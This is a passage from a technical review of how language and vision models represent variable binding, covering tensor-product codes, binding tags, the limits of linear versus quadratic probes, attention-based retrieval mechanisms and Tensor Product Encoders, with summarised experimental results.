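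Other ways of training a linear probe have the same problem. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) uses a standard result about readouts trained by gradient descent from zero or by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The output for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. If f_teacher − f_student is orthogonal to every filler in the training set, exchanging the teacher and the student changes none of those similarities, so the probe's output stays the same. Adding more pairs of people to the training set won't help unless some of them overlap with the new pair.

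Transfer is easier if the activation also holds a role signal that doesn't depend on the filler. A tensor product can supply one by itself. Suppose every person's vector has a common part m, perhaps for being a person, so that f = m + f′. At that person's own token, where the activation might hold only their binding, the code splits in two:

f ⊗ r = m ⊗ r + f′ ⊗ r

The first term depends only on the role. A probe along m ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient) can read it for anyone, including people outside the training set. A varied training set helps here because the individual parts f′ tend to average out.

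In a vector for the whole sentence, the common part doesn't help a probe identify the agent, because it contributes m ⊗ (r_agent + r_patient) whichever person has which role. This is expected, since "is this person the agent?" has no answer until it is clear which person is meant. Dawlah and colleagues tested probes on pairs missing from the training set, where chance was 50 per cent. The probes scored 28 per cent at the end of the sentence and 59 to 64 per cent at the person's own token.

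Multiplication does have a use here. If the activation at a token is just the grid f rᵀ, a quadratic probe can compute:

(f rᵀ)ᵀ(f rᵀ) = |f|² r rᵀ

Only the length of the filler remains, so the probe can recognise the role even if the fillers have nothing in common. Dawlah and colleagues' assumption is therefore closer to the truth for reading the role of an arbitrary, unknown filler than for reading the filler of a known role.

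A researcher can also get transfer by keeping filler and role separate. The agent's unbinding vector works for every filler, but its output must still be compared with a filler's vector. In Zhang and McCoy's construction, these vectors are the rows of F, so one adds a row for each new person. The teacher's row could come from sentences in which the teacher is only ever the patient, and the resulting probe would still detect the teacher as agent. An ordinary probe stores only the combination of a particular filler with a particular role, so neither can be reused separately.

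### Comparing two tags

Reading binding tags is a different task, because the probe must determine whether two tokens have the same tag. Suppose the two possible tags are +t and −t, where t is a unit vector. The tokens have activations h₁ = y + st and h₂ = z + s′t, where y and z are their contents, both orthogonal to t, and s and s′ are +1 or −1. A linear probe that sees both activations computes the score w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + b. Let p = w₁ · t and q = w₂ · t, and let C be the part of the score that doesn't involve the tags.

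| Tags | Same? | Linear score | (h₁ · t)(h₂ · t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +t, +t | Yes | C + p + q | 1 |
| −t, −t | Yes | C − p − q | 1 |
| +t, −t | No | C + p − q | −1 |
| −t, +t | No | C − p + q | −1 |

The two matching scores add up to 2C, and so do the two mismatching scores. If both matching scores are above some threshold, 2C is more than twice that threshold, so at least one mismatching score must be above it too. No choice of weights avoids this, but the product in the last column separates the cases perfectly. This is the exclusive-or problem, which also arose when using a probe to identify the agent from word order and grammatical voice.

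The conclusion also holds with more tags. A linear score is always the sum of one number for the first token's tag and another for the second's. Its average over matching pairs therefore equals its average over all pairs, and so also its average over mismatching pairs.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes to detect whether two signs, embedded at random in 64 dimensions, were equal. A linear probe scored 50.1 per cent, and a quadratic probe scored 100 per cent. The best possible linear rule classifies three of the four sign combinations correctly, but standard training doesn't find it. The matching and mismatching examples have the same average activation, so the training loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

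The same limit applies to some questions about tensor products. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a linear readout of separately coded components can only assign a value to each component and add the values. A probe can therefore test whether the agent outranks the patient, by subtracting the patient's rank from the agent's, but not whether the two are on the same team, which is the tag problem with teams as tags.

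A more flexible probe may not solve this either. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied linear readouts on top of very wide networks with random weights. These readouts can learn the right answer for every pair of items in the training set, but their output for an unseen pair is only a sum of one value per item. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, they cannot infer that A matches C. The theorem assumes that all distinct items are equally dissimilar. It does not apply to a product probe for tags, because the same few tag vectors recur with different contents.

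### Products in real models

Subject-verb agreement is a natural test because it depends on both words, which agree when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor ran 30 linear probes on each word in three small Pythia language models and tried several ways of combining the 60 scores. They measured how often a randomly chosen agreeing pair scored higher than a disagreeing one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. A weighted sum achieved 73 to 76 per cent, and adding a single product of two weighted sums raised this to 90 to 96 per cent. The weighted sum probably beats chance because singular and plural words are not evenly mixed in ordinary text and the other probes supply extra clues.

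Lee and Kondor found a smaller gap between a weighted sum and a product in a safety task. The task was to flag harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which is an exclusive-or of risk and refusal. The weighted sum scored 0.906 on the same measure, and the product scored 0.976. A monitor that only needs to catch harmful requests that the model answers can use a weighted sum, because it looks for a single combination of risk and refusal rather than comparing the two.

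It seems better to read the parts with linear probes and multiply their scores than to apply a quadratic probe directly to the activations. An activation with 5,120 entries has about 13 million pairwise products, so a quadratic probe can easily overfit the training data. On the agreement task, probes given the full activations did 20 to 32 points worse than the product of linear scores.

Vision models provide larger tests. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. They model each activation as a feature part plus a binding part, much like content plus a tag. In DINOv2-Large, a quadratic probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.6 per cent for always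 answering "different", and it clearly outperformed the linear probe from the middle layers onwards. The quadratic probe's success is more informative than the linear probe's weaker result, because their linear probe adds a weighted sum of one patch's activation to the same weighted sum of the other's, and so could not have compared object identities however the model encoded them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, looked for binding in the single vector that DINOv2-Large uses to summarise an image. Each image contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes, and they tried to tell from the vector which of the 64 combinations were present. They then subtracted the information about which individual colours and shapes were present. A linear probe recovered 0.8 per cent of the remaining information, and a quadratic probe recovered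 37.9 per cent.

The 0.8 per cent figure is a somewhat strict estimate, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape information that a quadratic probe finds. Subtracting only what a linear probe finds raises the figure to about 9 per cent, still far below the quadratic result.

If the summary vector were a clean sum of colour ⊗ shape products, a linear probe could read "there is a red square" directly. One code that would fit the results better binds each feature to a location:

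Σ (colour ⊗ location + shape ⊗ location), summed over the objects

One linear step can extract the locations of everything red, and another the locations of everything square, but finding whether any of these locations match requires multiplying the two results. Huang and colleagues found that a quadratic probe built from one reusable part per colour and one per shape worked almost as well as an unrestricted quadratic probe, as expected under this code. However, their experiment doesn't show that location links the features.

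Most of the binding information was in the individual patches. A probe that could select patches recovered 94 per cent of the binding information beyond colours and shapes, while the best probe on the summary vector recovered 42 per cent.

### What each code allows

The entries in the table below hold if an activation matches its code exactly and contains nothing else. Real activations also contain noise and unrelated content, and often mix several codes, so the entries are predictions to test on any actual model.

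| Type of fact | Coding scheme | Can a linear probe read it? | Does it transfer to new fillers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is mentioned | Plain sum or tensor product | Yes | No, each filler needs its own weights |
| The doctor is the agent | Plain sum | No | No |
| The doctor is the agent | Tensor product | Yes | Only if the new filler's vector is known |
| The doctor is the agent | Convolution, entrywise product or permutation | Yes, with some noise | Only if the new filler's vector is known |
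| The doctor is the agent | Separate directions | Yes | No |
| Which of two people is the agent, from a whole-sentence vector | Tensor product | Yes, for pairs in the training set | Not if the filler differences are orthogonal |
| The person at this token is the agent | Tensor product at that token | Yes, for people in the training set | Yes, if people's vectors share a common part |
| The agent outranks the patient | Tensor product | Yes | Yes, if rank has its own direction |
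| The agent and patient are on the same team | Tensor product | No, it needs a product | With a product, if team has its own directions |
| Two tokens have the same tag | Additive tags | No, it needs a product | With a product, yes |
| The red object is the square one | Colour and shape each bound to location | No, it needs a product | With a product, if the new feature's vector is known |

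## How do language models bind entities to attributes?

After reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London," a language model can answer "Where does Bob live?" only if it has recorded that Bob goes with London and can find that record when it reaches the question. Attention lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, so a transformer doesn't need to put both facts in one vector, as a tensor product does. An *attention head* computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token so far. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. If "Bob" and "London" had matching binding tags, a head could use the tag on one to find the other.

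### Tags on tokens

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that models do this. They call the tags binding IDs, the people entities and the places attributes. On their account, a model processes the example in four steps:

1. It assigns a tag to each pair, 0 for Alice and Paris and 1 for Bob and London. The tag doesn't depend on the names.
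2. The activation at each person's token holds the person and the tag.
3. The activation at each city's token holds the city and the tag.
4. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the city whose tag matches Bob's.

They also proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the content:

h(Bob) = f(Bob) + s₁

h(London) = g(London) + t₁

The vectors s₁ and t₁ are the two halves of tag 1, one for entities and one for attributes. They needn't be equal, as long as the model treats them as a match.

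The main experiments used LLaMA-30B and sentences such as "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", so the model also had to recall that the capital is Bangkok. In the first test, Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second text about other people and countries, then copied one country's activation into the same place in the first run, keeping the first text's other activations fixed. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person paired with the replaced country, and its answer for the other person stayed the same. The copied activation came from a text about somebody else, so the model wasn't relying on a record of the person's name in the country's activation.

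The second test changed the tokens' apparent positions. LLaMA uses position only when attention compares two tokens, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without altering its content. Swapping the positions of the two people barely affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general preference for later tokens, regardless of which person they belong to.

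The third test shifted the tags themselves, using the mean activation of the second country minus that of the first, averaged over 500 texts. If tags are additive, the contents cancel and leave t₁ − t₀. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should then exchange their tags. The same method applies to the people. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by the original text, so a score near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city.

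| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same change with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Countries' | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| People's | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

One exchange breaks the matches and a second restores them, just as flipping one of two signs changes their product but flipping both does not. The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, so the direction of the shift matters.

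Exchanging the tags also affects reasoning that depends on the binding. In a harder task, the question listed the favourite colours of people living in various capitals, and the model had to work out a named person's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Exchanging one set of tags reduced this to between 24 and 28 per cent, and exchanging both brought it back to between 71 and 77 per cent.

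Tags form a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags on two pairs with mixtures of known tags in various proportions, some with negative weights. The smaller LLaMA-13B distinguished the pairs whenever the new tags were far enough from each other, but did no better than chance when they were close together. Tags also transfer between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from a task about favourite foods, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31 per cent with random vectors, which is about chance.

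Every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags, and the shifts worked better in larger models. But they found an exception in Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions. They gave it prompts with answer options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and varied which letter went with which option. Copying the activations at the last part of the word "Negative" and the space after it from one prompt into another was enough to change the letter the model gave, although the text at those tokens was the same in both prompts. Those activations must have held the letter as well as the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

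### What the tags record

The numbers 0 and 1 suggest that a tag records the order of the pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a signal for order using texts that place seven items in seven boxes. One text begins with coffee in Box Z, followed by a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They took the activation of the box's letter in the question "Box Z contains the" and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

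To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the first box's activation along it in equal steps. In the text above, the answer changed from the coffee to the stone after one step and to the map after two. The third step should have produced the fourth item, a coat, but gave the map again, and the next three steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh items. The map probably repeated because each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so two equal steps can land in the same range. Averaged over many texts, each item scored highest after roughly the number of steps needed to reach its place.

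Adding filler words at the start of a text changes the boxes' token positions but not their order. The signal correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This is compatible with the position test on LLaMA. The model probably computes the order while processing the text, so moving an activation afterwards doesn't change the order stored in it.

The ordering signal also appears when the text doesn't bind anything. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the coffee and Box Z together without putting one inside the other, and the order signals of the items and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before. Matching signals therefore indicate which items belong together if the text relates them, but not whether it does.

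### Three ways to find the answer

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that order alone doesn't explain how models retrieve items.

They distinguish three mechanisms. In positional retrieval, the model uses Bob's position in the second group to retrieve the city from that group. In lexical retrieval, it uses the name "Bob" to retrieve the city bound to that name. In reflexive retrieval, it uses a pointer that originates at the answer's token and points back to that token.

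The reflexive mechanism lets a model answer questions such as "Who lives in London?" even though each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes "Bob", it hasn't yet reached "London", so the activation at "Bob" can't include the city's name, and a search for the person bound to "London" would find nothing. When the model reaches "London", it can store a pointer to "Bob" there. When "London" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve the pointer and use it to find "Bob".

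In ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by pairing texts for which they disagree. With the people and cities used here, their design looks like this:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Alice, Paris | Bob, London | Carol, Rome | Dave, Oslo | Where does Dave live? |
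| Second text | Bob, Paris | Alice, Rome | Carol, London | Dave, Oslo | Where does Alice live? |

They ran the model on the second text and copied the activation at the final token into the run on the original text. They chose the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so the activation should encode how to find the city but not the city itself. If it encodes "second pair", the model will answer London. If it encodes "Alice", the answer will be Paris, and if it is a pointer to "Rome", the answer will be Rome. If the copied activation has no effect, the answer will still be Oslo.

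With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the one it pointed to, as if the model represented position only roughly. The mechanism became less reliable for middle positions as the researchers added groups, and linear probes also distinguished those positions less well.

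The model compensates for this with the other two mechanisms. It mainly uses lexical retrieval when the answer comes last in its group, as "London" does in "Bob lives in London", and mainly uses reflexive retrieval when the answer comes first. When the answer is in the middle of a three-item group, the model uses both.

The model could also answer Rome in this design if the copied activation already contained that answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer that did not occur in the original text. Gemma-2-2B did not produce that answer, as expected if the activation carried only a pointer, since the text had nothing for it to point to. When they copied the activation from one layer later, Gemma-2-2B did produce it, so the model had retrieved the answer by that layer.

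Blocking attention between particular tokens gave further evidence. When the answer came first in its pair, the researchers blocked attention from the queried word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence. Accuracy fell to 6 per cent, presumably because the pointer could no longer reach the question. When the answer came last, they blocked attention from the queried word to every listed item at all layers, and accuracy was still 90 per cent, because a lexical search needs only the word itself.

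Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ varies with p and is greatest for the middle groups. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the group.

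They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers in a task about musicians and compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations of p, l and r. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the formula scored 0.95. A purely positional rule scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely, partly because it gives neighbouring groups zero probability. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a single point lowered the score to 0.85.

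These scores describe runs in which the mechanisms point to different groups. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and the other relevant mechanism point to the same group, the model consistently gave the answer from that group. The positional rule would therefore score much higher than 0.44 on ordinary text.

The formula still worked when filler sentences between the groups made the text about ten times longer, but lexical retrieval gradually weakened. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the order of the groups in the first half of the text was almost unreadable, except for the first group. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

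### A grid of entities and relations

A single tag per pair isn't enough when each person has several attributes. If Bob was born in Oslo and lives in London, the model has to record not only that both cities are linked to Bob, but also which is his birthplace and which is his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied this case using texts about three entities and four relations. One set of texts gave three people's birthplaces, current homes, favourite cities and least favourite cities. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the facts as short stories and used 1,000 stories in each of five domains.

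Each attribute can be labeled with two numbers, which give the order in which the text introduces its entity and its relation. If Alice comes before Bob and birthplaces come before homes, London as Bob's home is labeled (2, 2). Dai and colleagues tried to predict these numbers from the attribute's activation using partial least squares, which finds a few directions along which the activations and the labels vary together. At layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the activations along the first two directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. They found a similar grid in Qwen3-8B.

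This is what one would expect if the activation were approximately a sum of three parts:

h(London) ≈ g(London) + e₂ + r₂

The vector e₂ marks the second entity, and r₂ marks the second relation. Like other additive tags, these vectors work only because London has its own token.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the grid. They moved an attribute's activation to many points on the plane and measured how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer. The score was highest in the attribute's own part of the grid, which they call its *cell*, and fell smoothly with distance from it.

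They also steered one index at a time. Their questions gave an example instead of naming the relation. They asked, for example, which city goes with Jose if Sean goes with Perm. Perm is where Sean lives now, so the model has to infer that the question is about current homes. The researchers averaged the difference between neighbouring relation indices and added it to the activation of "Perm" in the question. This lowered the score of Jose's current home and raised the score of the city in the next relation to him. Shifting the entity index of "Jose" instead favoured the next person's city. So the model seems to take the relation index from the example and the entity index from the name, then look up the attribute with that pair of indices.

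Dai and colleagues found that increasing the activations along the grid's directions in this subspace sharply reduced accuracy. As a control, they added the same amounts along random directions outside it, which had little or no effect. The result shows that the grid's directions matter, although random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are a fairly weak control. The experiments with a single index are stronger evidence because they test a prediction about which answer should become more likely.

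The indices reflect meaning as well as order. When a text contained relations with similar meanings, such as two jobs that a person disliked, their attributes had similar codes in the grid. The grid also shifts between domains. A decoder trained on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another, and adding a correction vector to the activations improved its predictions. But the formula for this correction uses the average difference for each cell separately, so calculating it requires knowing the cells in the new domain. The correction therefore guarantees some improvement, and a monitor can't yet use it to read a new domain without labels. In a dataset of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the signal when the passages resembled their training texts.

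### Tags for abstract variables

Models can also tag tokens according to how they relate to one another. If a prompt gives the examples "cup dog cup" and "pen sky pen", then begins a third with "hat tree", the next word should be "hat", because the rule is ABA. With the examples "cup dog dog" and "pen sky sky", the rule is ABB and the answer is "tree". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B on such problems, using arbitrary tokens. The model answered 95 per cent correctly after two examples.

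Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word it repeats. The researchers propose that these heads copy the earlier word's position in the example rather than the word itself, which marks the third word as an A or a B, whatever the word is. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has that role in the unfinished example. The researchers compare this last step to following a pointer in a program, where a variable holds the memory address of a value.

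To separate the role from the word, one experiment compared examples such as "cup dog cup" (ABA) and "dog cup cup" (ABB). Both end in "cup", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying activations at the last word from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the rule in the source prompt. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads were also similar for words in the same role and different for the same word in different roles.

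### Why networks learn such tags

A network that learned separate rules for each word might answer many of these questions without reusable tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out which conditions lead to tags. Most of the networks were transformers with the same design as GPT-2 Small. Each problem had one complete example and one unfinished one.

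Their main measure is the *flip rate*, the fraction of new prompts on which adding a vector switches the network to the correct answer for the other rule. To get the vector, they average the activation at the example's third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts that use the same words, then take the difference. Adding it to a new ABA prompt should make the network behave as if the rule were ABB. A high flip rate means that one vector represents the change of role for words in general.

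| What Li and Webb varied | Least diverse setting | More diverse setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words restricted to one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The low flip rate of the networks with 200 training examples is unsurprising, because they had not learned to solve new problems. The results for restricted words are more informative. When half the vocabulary appeared only as A and half only as B, the networks still did well on new problems of the same kind, but they had apparently learned which words go with which role instead of a general code for roles. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles of the words, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed if every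 word had been restricted during training, whereas those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

The flip rate also depends on training time. The researchers measured it when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. In networks with 50 or 100 words, it rose sharply after much further training on the same data.

They found similar effects in a task like the Alice and Bob example. The network read two entity-attribute pairs and a repeated entity, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to produce "tall". Swapping the binding tags flipped the answer in 23 per cent of cases with a vocabulary of five, and in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. The flip rate was 100 per cent when every word could be either an entity or an attribute, and 44 per cent when each word had a fixed type. Names of people and cities have fixed types in sentences about where people live, so in this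 respect natural text gives a network less reason to learn general tags, although its vocabulary is far larger.

Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and received the whole sequence as one long vector, also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent on both tasks. A network therefore doesn't need attention to acquire a role code that a fixed vector can change. But the flip rate doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the code. Even Li and Webb's transformers, which developed symbol abstraction heads, applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B, by rotating the activation at the final position so that the correct word ended up in the part that determines the output.

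### Getting from a tag to a fact

Linear methods find these tags easily, often in just a few dimensions. They usually recover an address, such as "second pair". If the activation at the token "London" contains only the city and an order tag, a researcher who trains a linear probe there to detect whether Bob lives in London also needs the other token with that tag to learn who lives there.

| Text | London's tag | Does Bob live in London? |
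|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. | 1 | Yes |
| Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris. | 0 | No |
| Bob lives in London. Alice lives in Paris. | 0 | Yes |
| Bob lives in Paris. Alice lives in London. | 1 | No |

A probe trained on the first two texts can score 100 per cent by reading the tag at "London", but it then gets the other two wrong. If the training set includes all four, that tag does not help by itself, because each of its values occurs equally often with yes and no. The answer also depends on Bob's tag, and combining the two tags is the exclusive-or problem, which no weighted sum can solve.

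Attention heads can solve it because they multiply. Let x be the activation that produces the query and y the one that produces the key. The head multiplies them by its matrices W_Q and W_K, so their dot product is:

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K) y

If x contains Bob's tag s₁ and y contains London's tag t₁, the attention score includes the term s₁ᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)t₁. Training can make such terms large for matching tags and small for mismatched ones, even though s₁ and t₁ are different vectors. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that attention heads might compare tags in this way.

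Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find the directions involved. They average the outer product of query and key over pairs that match in one feature, then subtract the average over pairs that don't, keeping other features the same. The difference shows which query directions correspond to which key directions. They first tested the method on a single attention head trained to find an item from two hidden codes, which the item and the query represented differently. When they swapped two items' codes along these directions, all the attention moved from one item to the other. They then used the method to locate low-dimensional binding features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

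A monitor can make the same comparison with a probe that multiplies the tags of two activations, or it can decode each token's index and look for matches. Dai and colleagues tested decoding on short texts that state where a nurse and a CEO live and then give the sex of the person living in each place. From the activation at "female", their decoder identified the right person's index in 94 to 95 per cent of cases, whether or not the facts followed the stereotype. This exceeds the average accuracy reported for propositional probes, an earlier method for reading whole facts. The decoder outputs only an index, so a monitor would still need to work out which person was introduced first.

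For lexical retrieval to work, the activation at "London" must contain something that identifies Bob. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found such information at the listed items' tokens in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe might therefore read Bob's name there without comparing tags, whatever the order of mention. This is compatible with the first copying experiment on LLaMA, in which a country copied from a text about someone else still worked, because with only two pairs the positional signal is strong enough to find the answer even if the name doesn't match. However, the activation at "Bob" can't contain "London", which comes later, and the model relies less on the name stored at "London" as the text between the pairs grows.

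## Are hidden states built like tensor products?

A transformer can keep bindings apart by storing them at different tokens, but some networks have to fit a whole sequence into one vector. A recurrent network has a single activation, its *hidden state*, which it updates with each token. In many designs, a second network, the decoder, then produces the output from the final hidden state alone. If the task is to repeat the digits 2, 1, 7, that vector has to record which digit came in which position. A language model may similarly store information about a whole sentence at the full stop, since that is the first token after the sentence. Researchers have tested whether such vectors are tensor products by fitting tensor products to them.

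### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, began with recurrent networks that handled sequences of one to six digits and had 60-entry hidden states. They chose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, and then trained a formula to reproduce each hidden state:

h ≈ W vec(f₁r₁ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ)

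Training adjusted the digit vectors, the role vectors and the matrix W to minimize the squared error. McCoy and colleagues then gave the formula's vectors to the original decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often the output was still correct. This *substitution accuracy* is high only if the formula reproduces the information the decoder uses.

| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Same role for every digit |
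|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort the digits | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The bag-of-digits scheme in the last column fails on every task that depends on input order, but does almost as well as the other schemes on sorting, which does not. So the networks seem to have kept position information only when the task required it.

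The formula did not fit networks that read and wrote the digits in both directions at once. For these, no set of roles got above 18 per cent on copying, though the networks had also learned the task less well, with an accuracy of 83 per cent. McCoy and colleagues also fitted four sentence encoders, and on most tasks a bag of words approximated them about as well as any structured scheme. The clearest exception was SPINN, which builds up a sentence along its grammatical tree. When a classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, it gave the same answer for the approximation of SPINN as for the original in 76 per cent of cases with tree positions as roles, and in 58 per cent with a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training tasks, like the sorting task, may not have needed much structure.

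In their checks, substitution accuracy was close to zero without W, so the hidden state is at best a linear transformation of the grid of products. The formula also fitted the reversing network almost as well with an entrywise product of 60-entry vectors in place of the outer product (99.3 per cent, against 99.6). This is unsurprising, since the compressed binding schemes fit the same formula with a different W. A good fit therefore supports the whole family of binding schemes, not the outer product in particular.

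### The Tensor Product Encoder

Zhang and McCoy add a constant vector b to the formula and call the result a *Tensor Product Encoder*. They fit it to the copying and reversing networks described earlier, which were simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. GRUs and LSTMs have gates that control how much of the hidden state each new token overwrites.

Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97 per cent. The encoder explained most of the variation in the hidden states, with an average R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the simple network that reverses its input, R² was only 0.83, but the decoder's output was always correct, so the decoder could produce the right output without the variation that the formula missed.

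For natural language, Zhang and McCoy used the earlier sentences about people with 77 occupations, which combine every subject and object with five verbs. They used subject, verb and object as the roles. R² was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which produce one vector per sentence. For the last layer of three language models, R² at the full stop was 0.74 (GPT-OSS-20B), 0.71 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B).

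Zhang and McCoy think the language models may score lower because their training doesn't specifically make the full stop summarise the sentence. These sentences differ only in the three words, and the encoder can give each word in each role any vector. It can't represent an effect of a combination, such as something that "chef" and "teach" contribute only when they occur together. If the encoder's training found the best fit, 26 to 36 per cent of the variation at the full stop comes from such combinations. R² doesn't indicate whether the models use that part of the variation.

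### Analogies, features and patches from one fit

Once they had an encoder for a network, Zhang and McCoy used it to reproduce the results of several standard methods, including the linear probes discussed earlier.

One is the additive analogy. If hidden states are tensor products, changing the second digit from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector, W vec((f₅ − f₁)r₂ᵀ), whatever the other digits are. The hidden states of four sequences should then satisfy:

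h(2 1 7) − h(3 1 0) + h(3 5 0) ≈ h(2 5 7)

In the trained networks, the vector closest to the left-hand side was correct in 99.2 per cent of cases. Computing the added vector from the encoder worked at least as well and needed one run of the network instead of three. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the encoder's predictions for a change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real changes.

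The encoder can also supply the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The feature for "linguist as subject" unbinds the subject role and compares the result with the vector for "linguist". Zhang and McCoy built one such feature for each of the 159 word-role pairs and measured how often it was more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it. The average over six models was 99 per cent. SAEs that they trained with the pairs as labels also scored 99 per cent, while ordinary SAEs, which had the harder task of learning without labels, scored 89 per cent.

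The constructed SAEs reconstructed the activations with an average R² of 0.96. For Qwen3-8B, the SAE's R² was 0.99, compared with 0.71 for the encoder. The SAE can score higher because its features take graded values that can also carry other information, while the encoder treats each pair as either present or absent.

These results concern reading. To test whether the structure affects what a model does, Zhang and McCoy used activation patching on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Instead of copying an activation from a run with "actor" in place of "linguist", they computed the difference between the two activations from the encoder:

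W vec((f_linguist − f_actor)r_subjectᵀ)

They compared the effects of the computed and ordinary patches at every layer and token position in three language models, and the correlation was at least 0.9998 in each. Patching most positions probably has almost no effect under either method, which makes agreement easier, but the average difference was also only about 0.001 on a scale measuring how far a patch restores the other prompt's answer.

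### Separate codes fit just as well

None of this distinguishes a tensor product from a simpler code with an unrelated vector for every token in every position. Write v(a, j) for the vector that token a contributes in position j. The hidden state is then:

h = b + v(a₁, 1) + v(a₂, 2) + … + v(aₙ, n)

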